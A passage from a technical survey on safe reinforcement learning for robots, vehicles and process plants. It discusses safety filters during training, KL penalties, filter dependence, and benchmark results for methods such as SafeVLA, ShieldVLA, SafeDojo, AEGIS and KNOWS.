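The formula removes unsafe actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Most filters instead use projection, which replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. In the feed valve example, projection would change high feed to medium feed. If the engineer trains with the KL penalty alone and adds this filter afterwards, all the probability that training had put on high feed moves to medium. The valve is then at low feed 29% of the time and at medium feed 71%, compared with 51% and 49% in the ideal solution.

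Training inside the filter avoids most of this shift. The policy learns that proposing high feed earns only the reward for medium feed, which is 2. The closed form gives proposals of 46% low, 45% medium and 9% high, so the valve is at low feed 46% of the time and at medium 54%. On reward minus KL divergence from the original reference policy, the resulting valve settings score 1.318, compared with 1.322 for the ideal solution and 1.228 for adding the filter after training.

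More generally, if the KL penalty compares the policy's proposed actions with the reference policy's, the best policy inside the filter executes the filtered reference policy's actions with their probabilities reweighted by $e^{Q/\beta}$. Projection can also supply an action that the reference policy never takes, such as emergency braking, where the formula based on removing unsafe actions has no solution.

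The KL penalty remains meaningful when both policies pass through the same filter. Let $b$ be the action the filter executes when the policy proposes $a$, and let $\pi_\phi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref},\phi}$ be the two policies' distributions over executed actions. Since the proposal determines the executed action in the same way for both policies, the chain rule for KL divergence gives, in any one state,

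$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\phi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref},\phi}) + \mathbb{E}_b\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(a|b)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|b)\big)\big] .$$

The last term cannot be negative, so filtering both policies cannot increase the divergence between them. For the policy trained with the KL penalty alone, the filter reduces the divergence from 0.68 to 0.35 nats.

The KL penalty has to compare the filtered policy with the filtered reference policy. Projection often gives a positive probability to actions exactly on the boundary of the safe set. An ordinary Gaussian reference policy gives that boundary zero probability, so the divergence from the unfiltered reference can be infinite. The engineer also has to measure the divergence while the filter is running, because a filtered machine visits different states from an unfiltered one. If the filter stores a backup plan,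 that plan counts as part of the state.

Removing unsafe actions and rescaling the remaining probabilities gives no such assurance. Suppose two policies each choose an unsafe action 98% of the time. One chooses low feed 1.9% of the time and medium feed 0.1%, and the other does the reverse. The KL divergence between them is 0.05 nats before the unsafe actions are removed and 2.65 nats after. A filter that resamples from the policy until it gets a safe action has the same effect.

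### Training inside a filter need not cost performance

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a filter need not limit what a policy can learn, although many researchers have assumed that it must. They define a perfect filter as one that always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. An action is safe if every possible next state lies in the largest safe set.

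With a perfect filter in place, the best achievable return equals that of the best safe policy. It is at least as high because the filter doesn't change the behavior of a policy that always acts safely. It can't be higher, since any policy combined with the filter is itself a safe policy. A policy that comes within some margin of the best return inside the filter is therefore within the same margin of the best safe policy, provided that the same filter stays in place during use.

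The theorem assumes that:

- every training episode starts in the safe set;
- the dynamics and the reward do not change, and the reward is bounded;
- the filter is perfect and does not change.

Only small systems have nearly perfect filters. If a filter also blocks some safe actions, the same reasoning shows that training can at best find the best policy the filter allows. A reward model learned from comparisons satisfies the assumption about the reward only while the engineer keeps the model fixed, because updating it with new comparisons changes the problem. The theorem also does not cover a KL penalty, although the derivation above leads to a similar conclusion with the filtered reference policy.

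Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two tasks with hand-written rewards, using five training runs for each method. One filter simulated a learned backup manoeuvre and checked that it would bring the car safely to a stop. It had no violations in training on either task. Another filter relied on a network's estimate of safety and let some violations through, though fewer than standard reinforcement learning or a method with an average-cost constraint. With both filters, final returns matched or exceeded those of these alternatives. When the task was to drive fast around a circle inside a walled square, the policy trained with the stopping filter also learned faster and ended with a higher return.

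FAITH compares training a policy with a safety filter to adding the filter afterwards. On a simulated car task, Zhang and colleagues' policy trained with the filter earned a return of 19.2 and was always safe. When they removed the filter from training, the return fell to 9.0 and safety fell to 98.4%.

### When different proposals look the same

Training a policy inside a safety filter removes some of the learning signal. If a robot near a wall may move at up to 1.0 m/s, the filter reduces proposals of 1.2 and 3.0 m/s to 1.0 m/s, and both earn the same reward. The reward therefore doesn't favor the smaller proposal, and the policy's proposals can drift far into the unsafe range. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

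During training, the engineer can treat the safety filter as part of the machine, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, or as the last layer of the policy, so that training computes gradients through it. The best achievable return is the same either way. In a comparison of the two approaches, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, although suitable corrections could remove this disadvantage.

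The usual correction subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. A KL penalty also distinguishes between proposals that lead to the same executed action, but it pulls the policy towards the reference policy, which may itself propose unsafe actions. In the feed valve example, the policy still proposes high feed 9% of the time, more often than the reference policy does. An engineer who wants the filter to intervene rarely therefore needs the correction penalty as well as the KL penalty.

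### Policies that depend on the filter

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a controller to fly a small quadrotor in a figure of eight. They set the position limits slightly inside the path, so following the path perfectly would violate them. They used a predictive safety filter, started each episode from a state the filter could keep safe, and penalised the filter's corrections. The table shows simulation results, for which the highest possible return was 250.

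| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210 | 222 | 67% |
| Filter, moderate penalty for corrections | 214 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Filter, ten times that penalty | 211 | 211 | 0.2% |

No controller broke a limit in testing with the filter on. Training with the filter clearly helped during learning, but its advantage in final return over the best unfiltered method was small compared with the variation between tests. The few violations in training occurred because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter's optimisation always had a solution. The filter also made each simulated training step take about five times as long.

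The third column shows how much a policy can depend on its filter. With the moderate penalty, removing the filter cut the return from 214 to 31. The larger penalty prevented this drop on average, but all the controllers still broke limits without a filter. Controllers trained in simulation also flew a real quadrotor, five times each. The best controller trained with the filter achieved a return of 316 out of 375, compared with 312 for a baseline with a penalty for violations and 264 for the plain baseline.

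Yang, Werner and colleagues (*CBF-RL*, 2025) wanted trained policies that could work without a filter, because a humanoid robot has limited computing power and noisy estimates of its own state. During training, they used both a control barrier function filter and a reward term that penalised the policy for proposing unsafe actions. They measured how often the policy reached its goal without a collision in 1,000 random layouts of a simple simulated navigation task.

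| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Reward term only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Both | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, a policy trained with the filter but not the reward term did worse than one that had never had a filter. Adding the reward term fixed most of this, but training with both was barely better than training with the reward term alone when neither policy ran with a filter. The gap widened to about four percentage points when the researchers added random disturbances. About 7% of runs still failed without the filter, which is far too many for a hard limit.

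Yang and colleagues also used the combined method to train a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation, and ran it without a filter. The robot slowed down or turned away from obstacles even when commanded to walk into them. It also climbed steps 0.3 m high, where a policy trained without the method tripped. Yang and colleagues report no failure rates for the real robot, so the demonstrations show that the behaviour transfers to hardware but not how reliable it is.

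Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) give an example of such dependence in *Guided by Guardrails*. They trained a small wheeled robot in simulation to reach a goal behind an obstacle. The robot learned to reach the goal from every starting position with the filter on, but when the filter was off it drove straight through the obstacle, both in simulation and in the real arena. The network that estimated future reward had given high values to positions inside the obstacle because the filter had kept the robot from colliding with it.

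The robot did learn to avoid the obstacle when the researchers gradually removed the filter during training. But this method lets the policy take unsafe actions during training, so it is suitable only for a simulator. When limits must hold, it is sensible to keep the filter in use and treat the policy's good behaviour without it as a backup. Penalising corrections is still worthwhile because a policy that rarely needs the filter is less exposed to the filter's errors.

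### What people no longer see

A filter also limits what people can judge. If every recorded run was filtered, no segment shows the tank above 90 °C or the robot touching a person. The reward model's training loss then does not depend on its scores for those states, so the model may give them any value. The same gap in the training data caused the failures in the ReQueST trap experiment, but here the filter creates it by design.

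The gap does little harm while the filter stays the same, because the policy cannot reach those states. It matters when an engineer removes the filter or relaxes its limits. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter designed to relax as the data grow. It avoids both failures and states where a learned model of the machine is uncertain, and more data reduce that uncertainty. In two simulated tasks, the filter reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with established methods. The researchers retrain both the filter and the control policy from scratch in each round.

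With a reward learned from people, each relaxation would also let the policy reach states that nobody had judged. The policy might go there because the reward model scores them too highly. The engineer would need new comparisons before continuing to train.

Engineers could reasonably leave safety out of the comparisons, since the filter enforces the limits and people could then concentrate on quality. This saves effort, but makes the filter the only part of the system with information about danger. Alternatively, engineers could show people unsafe behaviour that never took place. Reddy and colleagues and Rahtz and colleagues did this with learned world models, and an engineer with a good simulator could turn the filter off in simulation. Asking people whether each segment is safe, as DROPJ does, would also give the safety limits more weight than an ordinary preference.

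A safety filter can also cause the learning algorithm to credit the wrong action. Suppose the policy proposes 1.5 m/s, the filter reduces it to 1.0 m/s, and people like the result. If the log contained only proposals, direct preference optimisation would make the 1.5 m/s proposal more likely. The reward model should therefore score the executed action, and the log should contain both the proposed and executed actions.

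*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a similar record for human interventions. When an operator takes over, the policy keeps running without controlling the robot, and the system logs the actions the policy would have taken. The method pairs each logged prediction with the operator's actions, which count as preferred, but leaves out predictions that the operator accepts when handing control back. A safety filter could produce pairs in the same way, with its correction preferred to the original proposal. These pairs would reflect the filter's limits rather than human judgement, so they are best stored separately from human comparisons.

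### A proposed pipeline

The following procedure is a proposal that combines these results. Nobody has tested it as a whole in the experiments described here.

1. Write down the hard limits and build the filter. Keep any certified emergency stop separate from it.
2. Run the reference policy inside the filter and count the interventions. If they are frequent, improve the reference policy before fine-tuning it.
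3. Record segments with the filter on, and log the state, the proposed action and the executed action at each step.
4. Ask people to compare these segments. Add simulated segments with the filter off, and ask whether each of those is safe.
5. Fit the reward model to states and executed actions, then keep it fixed for one round of training.
6. Fine-tune the policy inside the filter, in a simulator first if possible. Start every episode in the safe set. Apply the KL penalty to the proposals and add a penalty for corrections.
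7. Test the policy with the filter on, counting violations and interventions. Test it with the filter off only in the simulator, to see how much it depends on the filter.
8. Use the policy with the same filter. If the filter changes, return to step 2 and collect new comparisons for any states it now allows.

Researchers have tested several of these parts together, as the table shows.

| Work | Human judgements | Kept close to a reference | Limit | Where tested |
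|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (FDPP) | Yes | Yes | None | Simulated robots |
| Kazantzidis and colleagues (DROPJ) | Yes, with safety labels | No | Learned as part of the reward | Driving game |
| Dai and colleagues (Safe RLHF) | Yes, with safety labels | Yes | Average cost | Language model |
| Zheng and colleagues (FISOR) | No | Yes | Learned, aims for zero violations | Simulation |
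| Oh and colleagues | No | No | Filter in training and use | Simulated car |
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | No | No | Filter in training and use | Simulation, real quadrotor |
| Zhang and colleagues (FAITH) | No | No | Learned filter in training and use | Simulation, real humanoid |

None of these experiments combines human comparisons, a KL penalty and a filter. The Push-T task from FDPP would be an easy place to start, because it already has a reference policy, a person's comparisons and a forbidden zone with a simple shape. An engineer could put a filter around the zone, repeat the fine-tuning, and measure whether the tool still pushes the block to its target in about 90% of runs and how often the filter intervenes.

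## Robots and vehicles

In the proposed pipeline, the engineer sets the safety filter and people judge the behaviour it allows. In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) instead kept a four-legged robot's controller fixed and used a person's preferences to tune the filter. Newer work on large robot models and simulated cars mostly takes its safety signals from simulators or other AI models instead of people.

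### A filter tuned by preferences

The robot, a Unitree A1, had to walk between obstacles to reach a goal, using its own cameras to locate the obstacles. A simple hand-written controller chose a forward speed and a turning rate. A filter based on a control barrier function corrected these commands 20 times a second, and a separate walking controller moved the legs to follow them.

The barrier function $h$ starts from the distance to an obstacle and subtracts the combined radius of robot and obstacle. It also subtracts a term that is largest when the robot faces the obstacle. An ordinary filter would require $dh/dt \ge -\alpha h$, but that is enough only if the robot follows its commands exactly and knows where the obstacles are. Cosner and colleagues therefore added three safety margins:

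$$\frac{d\hat h}{dt} \ge -\alpha \hat h + \varphi\,\|g\|^2 + a + b\,\|v\| .$$

Here $\hat h$ is the barrier function calculated from the measured obstacle positions, $v$ contains the two commands, and $g$ describes how strongly those commands affect $\hat h$. The table describes the four settings and gives their values in four cases.

| Setting | Effect | Worst case | Preferred in simulation | Preferred indoors | Preferred outdoors |
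|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | How fast the robot may approach an obstacle | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| $\varphi$ | Margin for errors in following commands | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| $a$ | Constant margin for errors in obstacle positions | 0.0651 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $b$ | Margin for the same errors that grows with the commands | 0.485 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.02 |

The researchers proved that the robot stays in a slightly enlarged safe set if $a$ and $b$ are large enough. If the error in following commands is at most $\delta$, $h$ cannot fall below $-\delta^2/(4\alpha\varphi)$. They estimated the required $a$ and $b$ from worst-case assumptions about the measurement error. In simulation, these values kept the robot safe but prevented it from making progress towards the goal.

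### How SA-LineCoSpar chooses settings

A person watched the robot run with several different settings, said which runs they preferred, and labelled each run safe or unsafe. The algorithm, SA-LineCoSpar, models every combination of settings as having a hidden score. It fits these scores to the preferences with the Bradley-Terry model, and treats each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary run that scores zero, so a safe combination always scores higher than an unsafe one.

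1. Estimate the scores and their uncertainty, assuming that similar settings have similar scores.
2. Narrow the search to combinations already tried and those near a random line through the best one so far. The full grid has 13,310 combinations, too many to update every round.
3. Discard any combination whose estimated score is less than half a standard deviation above zero.
4. Draw three random sets of scores that are plausible given the feedback, and try the best combination under each. This gives uncertain combinations some chance of selection.

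The third step still admits combinations that have an estimated chance of almost one in three of being unsafe. Cosner and colleagues accepted this because the filter was always running, so they treated an "unsafe" run as undesirable rather than catastrophic. That is reasonable for a robot limited to 0.3 m/s among fixed obstacles, but a faster or heavier machine would need a stricter rule.

Maegan Tucker and colleagues developed the original LineCoSpar in 2020 for exoskeletons, which are powered frames that support a person's legs. It tunes the exoskeleton's gait from the wearer's preferences. Comfort is hard to measure from outside, but a wearer can easily say which of two gaits felt better.

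### What the quadruped gave up

Cosner and colleagues ran 30 rounds in simulation, with three new settings in each and the measured obstacle positions shifted by 0.1 m. They then ran seven rounds indoors and three outdoors on grass, ending each set once the user was satisfied. Only 30 of the 120 runs used the real robot. With the preferred settings, it got through the obstacles with safety violations that they describe as minor. They also tried the final settings on other obstacle layouts but give no failure rates.

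The preferred values of $b$ are far below the worst-case estimate, and the indoor value is zero. The search range for $b$ stopped at 0.05, so under that estimate no available combination could meet the theorem's condition. The outdoor choice also lowered $\varphi$ to 0.1, which allows $h$ to fall almost five times as far below zero as the indoor choice does for the same tracking error.

The loss of protection against measurement error may be smaller than it looks, because the preferred values of $a$ are well above the estimate. With speed limited to 0.3 m/s and turning to 0.4 rad/s, $\|v\|$ cannot exceed 0.5. The two worst-case margins total at most $0.0651 + 0.485 \times 0.5 \approx 0.31$, which is less than $a$ alone in all three preferred combinations. The required $a$ rises with $\alpha$, so this comparison does not restore the proof, but it suggests that people mainly replaced one kind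 of margin with another. A large $b$ also penalizes turning, which is probably why the worst-case settings left the robot stuck.

This experiment combined human feedback with a run-time filter on real hardware. It trained no policy, so it had no reward model over states and no KL penalty. Its weakness is that someone who wants the robot to get past an obstacle can loosen the limit. An engineer who needs the guarantee could restrict the search to settings that satisfy the theorem and let people choose among those.

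### Telling a robot what to avoid

With a vision-language-action model, a user can also state a preference in the instruction, such as "avoid the stove". *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current models follow such requests in 312 simulated tasks. It measures task completion separately from whether the robot respects the preference. When the request is to avoid an object, for example, it measures how close the robot came to that object.

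The models struggled to follow preferences without further training. Fine-tuning on demonstrations helped them learn single preferences, but they still had difficulty when several applied at once or conflicted with the task. A written instruction is thus a poor way to impose a limit, even when the model understands the words. The benchmark's preferences come from a prepared list, and a program generated the demonstrations, which people then reviewed.

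### SafeVLA: a budget for household hazards

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead trained the model itself to stay within the limit. They specified what counts as unsafe, provoked unsafe behaviour in simulation, and fine-tuned the model with an average-cost constraint and a Lagrange multiplier.

*SafeVLA* tests its method on Safety-CHORES, a benchmark that places a mobile robot with an arm in randomly generated homes, where it has to find and fetch objects. The project page lists the hazards as corners, blind spots, collections of fragile objects, dangerous equipment, and critical points. The method reduced the cumulative penalty for violations by 84% compared with the best earlier method, and task success rose slightly.

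SafeVLA calculates the safety cost from rules in the simulator, without human labels, but an engineer has to write new rules for a new environment. Because the constraint limits only the average cost, individual violations can still occur. In a later test by other researchers, a SafeVLA policy had an average cost of 1.82 per episode when navigating and 8.98 when fetching objects.

*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) cautions against reading such figures alone, because an episode can have a low cost either because the robot found a safer path or because the episode ended before the robot reached its goal. The researchers therefore report cost together with task completion and episode length. Their method leaves SafeVLA's weights unchanged and chooses among its possible actions at run time by looking at how each might continue.

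### ShieldVLA: learning where recovery is still possible

A multiplier applies the same price everywhere. The policy pays for its average cost even in an empty room, where caution achieves nothing. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, replace this with a learned estimate of the safe set. Their safety critic is a network that estimates whether an action leaves the robot able to stay safe, using a discounted form of the reachability equation:

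$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]\Big\},$$

where $\ell(s)$ is the present safety margin, positive in safe states and negative during a violation. The critic learns from recorded transitions and does not need a model of the robot.

When the critic scores the policy's usual action in a state above a small threshold, training there uses only the task reward. Otherwise, training ignores the task reward and pushes the action in the direction that raises $Q$. A multiplier tied to a cost budget controls the strength of that push, but it has no effect in states that the critic scores as safe.

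The discount makes $Q$ easier to learn but shortens the warning it gives. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable violation, after which it stays at −1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $Q$ becomes negative only when the violation is at most 68 steps away. If the robot takes 20 actions a second, this is about 3.4 seconds of warning, but a slowly heating reactor could need much more.

### Safety scores from a vision-language model

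The critic needs a margin for every camera image. To avoid labelling each image by hand, Tayal and Nambi had a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters answer a fixed set of questions about it, with scores from 0 to 1. For obstacle avoidance, the model rated how close the nearest obstacle was, whether the robot was heading towards an obstacle, whether it was touching one, how much of the obstacle was hidden, and how little room was left to manoeuvre. They weighted the five answers by hand and added them to get a severity score.

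To find the severity at which an image becomes unsafe, they used one label per episode, which recorded whether anything unsafe had happened. They gave each frame its episode's label and fitted a two-parameter logistic regression to convert severity into a margin. Harmless frames from an unsafe episode are therefore labeled unsafe, the same error that RLSF makes with whole segments. The error matters less here because the regression can only shift and scale the severity score, so it cannot learn to single out a particular harmless action as unsafe.

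Tayal and Nambi describe the episode labels as an outcome signal, which either a person or a simulator could provide. Most of the judgement comes from the vision-language model. Tayal and Nambi note that smaller models gave unreliable scores on rare kinds of failure.

The method was tested for 200 episodes in each of five simulated environments. In the table, safe success is the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without violating a constraint, and cost is the average total cost per episode.

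| Environment | No safety training: safe success, cost | SafeVLA: safe success, cost | ShieldVLA: safe success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car seen from above | 8%, 45.7 | 22%, 2.66 | 32%, 1.30 |
| Wheeled robot indoors | 30%, 22.2 | 34%, 14.6 | 54%, 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES, navigating | 45%, 13.2 | 59%, 1.82 | 68%, 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES, fetching | 15%, 14.1 | 34%, 8.98 | 49%, 5.50 |
| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle | 10%, 45.0 | 34%, 13.4 | 45%, 3.50 |

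Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA's cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average. The figures in the table show a somewhat smaller improvement, since the five reductions average 47% and the summed cost is 55% lower. ShieldVLA was still better on both measures in every environment. The cost reduction was smallest for navigation, at 21%, and largest for the robot arm, at 74%.

In a further test on the wheeled robot, the researchers kept the critic but used it as an ordinary penalty in every state. Cost was 7.80, close to half of SafeVLA's, but safe success was only 33%. Deciding state by state what to learn from raised safe success to 54% and lowered cost only to 6.90. The critic thus accounts for most of the gain in safety, and the state-by-state switching for most of the gain in completed tasks.

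The evidence for the vision-language scores is mixed. When a simple collision signal replaced them, the wheeled robot and the arm had much lower costs (2.80 and 1.20) but completed far fewer tasks safely. In the fetching task, the safe success rate was 60% with the collision signal and 49% with the scores. The scores seem to make the policy less overcautious in some environments, but they do not make it safer everywhere.

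Despite its name, ShieldVLA runs its trained policy without a shield. In every environment, the policy failed to complete the task safely in about a third or more of its episodes. Tayal and Nambi list tests on physical robots as a next step.

### SafeDojo: practising in imagined video

ShieldVLA's policy still has to make mistakes in a simulator to learn from them. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead trains the policy in a learned world model, which predicts video of what the robot would see after each group of eight actions. One network assesses from the predicted images whether the task is succeeding, and another predicts the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step.

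The policy generates 16 imagined trajectories from each starting scene. Training compares each trajectory's task reward and cost separately with the group averages, then combines the two comparisons using a Lagrange multiplier. A trajectory's cost is the average contact probability over its 16 riskiest steps, and the budget is 0.2. A three-step collision with contact probability 1 therefore has a cost of only $3/16 \approx 0.19$ if the other steps carry no risk, which is within the budget even before any averaging over trajectories.

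The training objective includes a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy, but the researchers set its weight to zero. They relied on clipping, which limits how far each update moves the policy, but the policy can still move further from its starting point over many updates.

All the examples of unsafe behaviour came from simulator recordings, which included 1,500 trajectories for each group of tasks, half of them with collisions. The method's main practical advantage is that adapting it to a real Franka arm took 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no unsafe robot data. People demonstrated the tasks but did not compare or label behaviour.

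The researchers tested SafeDojo on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which household objects obstruct a robot arm. With obstacles near the target object, SafeDojo completed 53.3% of episodes without a collision, compared with 45.0% for a policy trained by SafeVLA's method and 39.0% for a model trained only to imitate collision-free demonstrations. With obstacles along the arm's path, a layout not used in training, SafeDojo and SafeVLA performed almost equally (49.6% and 49.5%).

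On a real robot arm, SafeDojo averaged 76% task success and 70% safe success over five tasks, the best of the methods tested, so the robot touched an obstacle in about one of every 13 successful runs. The researchers advise caution about these results because they ran few trials.

The paper also states that keeping predicted cost within the budget proves little about the real world. The selected policy's mean predicted cost was 0.101, half the budget. Results also depended on the multiplier's starting value. In one task, raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 increased safe success from 38% to 58%, but raising it to 0.6 reduced safe success to 26%.

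### Filters for models that already exist

The methods described so far change the model's weights but don't check its final action. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the weights fixed and passes the model's actions through a control barrier function filter. Its system, AEGIS, gives a vision-language model the scene and the instruction and asks it to identify the most critical obstacle. An object detector and depth cameras locate that obstacle, and the system encloses it in one ellipsoid and the robot's gripper in another. The filter then keeps the two ellipsoids apart, which takes about a third of a millisecond per step.

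On SafeLIBERO, adding the AEGIS filter raised the share of episodes without collisions from 17% to 69%. Task success also rose, from 58% to 68%, because the arm stopped knocking objects into its own path. Hu and colleagues also tested the filter on a real Franka arm in two tasks with different obstacles. The arm hit the obstacles without the filter and avoided them with it, but the paper gives no success rates for these trials.

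Collisions still occurred in 31% of episodes, despite the proof that the gripper never hits the obstacle. The proof assumes that the system has found the right obstacle and that both ellipsoids fully enclose the real objects. But the vision-language model sometimes identifies the wrong object, and the detector sometimes gets an object's position wrong. To remove noise, the system also discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the obstacle's centre, which can cut off a real edge. The rest of the arm has no protection, so the elbow can hit something even when the gripper stays clear.

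The filter also assumes it can set the gripper's speed instantly. The same simplification caused the braking robot to hit the wall, although it matters less for a light arm moving slowly.

AEGIS performed less well in SafeDojo's experiments. Adding it to the model that had imitated collision-free demonstrations reduced task success from 52.1% to 32.4% and safe success from 39.0% to 28.5%. The share of successful runs that were collision-free rose from 75% to 88%, but fewer runs succeeded. The starting model was different, and SafeDojo's researchers were testing a rival method, so neither result is conclusive. One likely cause of the drop, which Hu and colleagues observed, is that the filter can push the arm into positions that the model rarely saw in training, and the model then fails to recover. Training the policy with the filter active would address this by giving it practice in those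 positions.

### When the obstacle moves

AEGIS identifies the obstacle once, at the start, because the vision-language model is too slow to run at every step. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, found a faster way to tell the target from the obstacles. Vision-language-action models contain many attention heads, small components that weight different parts of the image. In the model they used, one head reliably focuses on the object the robot is about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, reads that head at every step and treats everything else in view as an obstacle. If no object clearly stands out, the filter treats the target as an obstacle too.

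They added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared KNOWS with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. The table shows averages across the four groups of tasks.

| | Obstacle near the target: collisions, safe success | Obstacle in the path: collisions, safe success | Moving obstacle: collisions, safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 88%, 12% | 77%, 20% | 76%, 21% |
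| Obstacle located once | 18%, 63% | 24%, 56% | 71%, 26% |
| KNOWS | 24%, 60% | 31%, 54% | 27%, 56% |

The filter that located the obstacle only once gave almost no protection when the obstacle moved. KNOWS had about the same collision rate in all three cases. It did slightly worse than the other filter when obstacles were fixed, because that filter's exact position information stayed correct.

KNOWS takes 49 milliseconds to run its checks, barely within the 50 milliseconds available for each action at 20 actions a second. If no permitted action exists, it stops the arm, which does not help when the obstacle is moving. Park and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee. Their barrier function relaxes the condition that would prove two ellipsoids are apart, and like AEGIS, it protects only the gripper. All the tests were in simulation.

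Neither filter uses human feedback, but an engineer could attach either one to a model fine-tuned on human preferences. Although both nominally enforce a limit at every step, a collision rate of about 30% shows how much a hard limit depends on perception. In a factory cell, where the engineer can measure the fixed obstacles in advance, the same mathematics should give much better protection.

### Language models as judges of driving

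Experiments on vehicles have so far used human judgement or run-time limits, but not both together. In the DROPJ and PreSa studies, people labelled simulated driving, but there was no run-time filter. The 23-tonne loader had a filter, but its rewards were written by hand. As with robot arms, an AI model could do some of the labelling, and *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) examined whether that makes simulated cars safer.

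In the usual driving benchmarks, the cost stays at zero until the car hits something, so the learning algorithm gets no direct warning of an approaching crash. Tetteh and Fleming used CLIP, a pretrained network that measures how well an image matches a sentence. They compared images of the drive with descriptions of good driving and with warnings such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". They added a small bonus to the reward when the images closely matched the good descriptions, and used the average match with the warnings, alongside the real collision cost, to update the Lagrange multiplier.

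The average-cost budget was 25 per episode, and an episode counted as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100. The table compares the constrained algorithm with and without CLIP. The first three rows are settings in the driving simulator MetaDrive, with increasingly dense traffic and larger maps.

| Test | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP | 95% interval for the change, in percentage points |
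|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive, medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive, hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Car reaching a goal among hazards | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

The clear improvement in the hardest setting is therefore offset by a clear deterioration in the easiest one, though the latter result is based on only three training runs per method. Part of the improvement may also come from cars that hardly drive. In the hard setting, 28.6% of the CLIP policy's episodes had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without CLIP. Repeating the training with the same configuration changed the catastrophe rate in this setting by 8.2 percentage points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

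In a separate racing task, the scores showed no sign of rising in the 40 steps before a collision. The warnings also had a negligible effect on the multiplier. Even if the scores had risen before crashes, the multiplier would not have reflected the timing, because its update uses one average for a whole round of training.

This shows that an engineer should check whether such a score rises before an accident. It does not refute ShieldVLA's approach, which asks a larger model specific questions about distance and heading and passes the answers to a critic at each step. None of the racing policies completed a single stage of the track, and lower cost mostly meant a shorter drive. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* raises the same problem for household robots.

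Cosner and colleagues name vehicles as one of the next platforms for their method, and a car's following distance would suit it. The cruise-control filter of Ames and colleagues keeps a gap of at least 1.8 seconds, which is 45 m at 25 m/s. An engineer could calculate the shortest safe gap from the brakes and the road, fix it as a hard constraint, and use passengers' comparisons to choose any longer gap for comfort.

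The table below compares the studies. It includes three robot experiments from earlier sections: FDPP and BEE, which keep a policy close to a reference, and CBF-RL, which trains a policy inside a barrier filter.

| Study | Feedback | Anchor | Constraint | Test bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosner and colleagues (SA-LineCoSpar) | Human preferences and safety labels | Fixed hand-written controller | Filter at every step, with its margins tuned by preference | Simulated and real quadruped |
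| Zhang and colleagues (SafeVLA) | Simulator costs | Starts from a pretrained model | Average cost | Simulated homes |
| Tayal and Nambi (ShieldVLA) | Vision-language scores and one safety label per episode | Starts from a pretrained model | Learned safe set during training, none at run time | Five simulated environments |
| *SafeDojo* | Simulator collision labels | Starts from a model trained on demonstrations, KL weight zero | Average cost in imagined video | Simulated and real arm |
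| Hu and colleagues (AEGIS) | None | Model unchanged | Filter at every step, gripper only | Simulated and real arm |
| Park and colleagues (KNOWS) | None | Model unchanged | Filter at every step, gripper only | Simulated arm |
| Tetteh and Fleming | CLIP scores and simulator costs | None | Average cost | Simulated cars |
| FDPP | Human comparisons | KL penalty | None | Simulated arm and pushing tool |
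| BEE | Human corrections | Close to corrections and to the original model | None for safety | Simulated and real arms |
| CBF-RL | None | None | Filter during training only | Simulated and real humanoid |

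## Process plants and other industrial systems

A process plant's controller usually has minutes to decide, and the plant's limits are often quantities that a sensor can measure. A safety filter is therefore easier to build for a plant than for a robot that has to find obstacles with a camera. Even so, Gerold, Brandner and Lucia (2026) used no filter in a detailed experiment, described in *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback*. They fine-tuned the controller of a simulated bioreactor on a process expert's preference comparisons and relied on the reward to keep the process within its limit.

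### A simulated penicillin bioreactor

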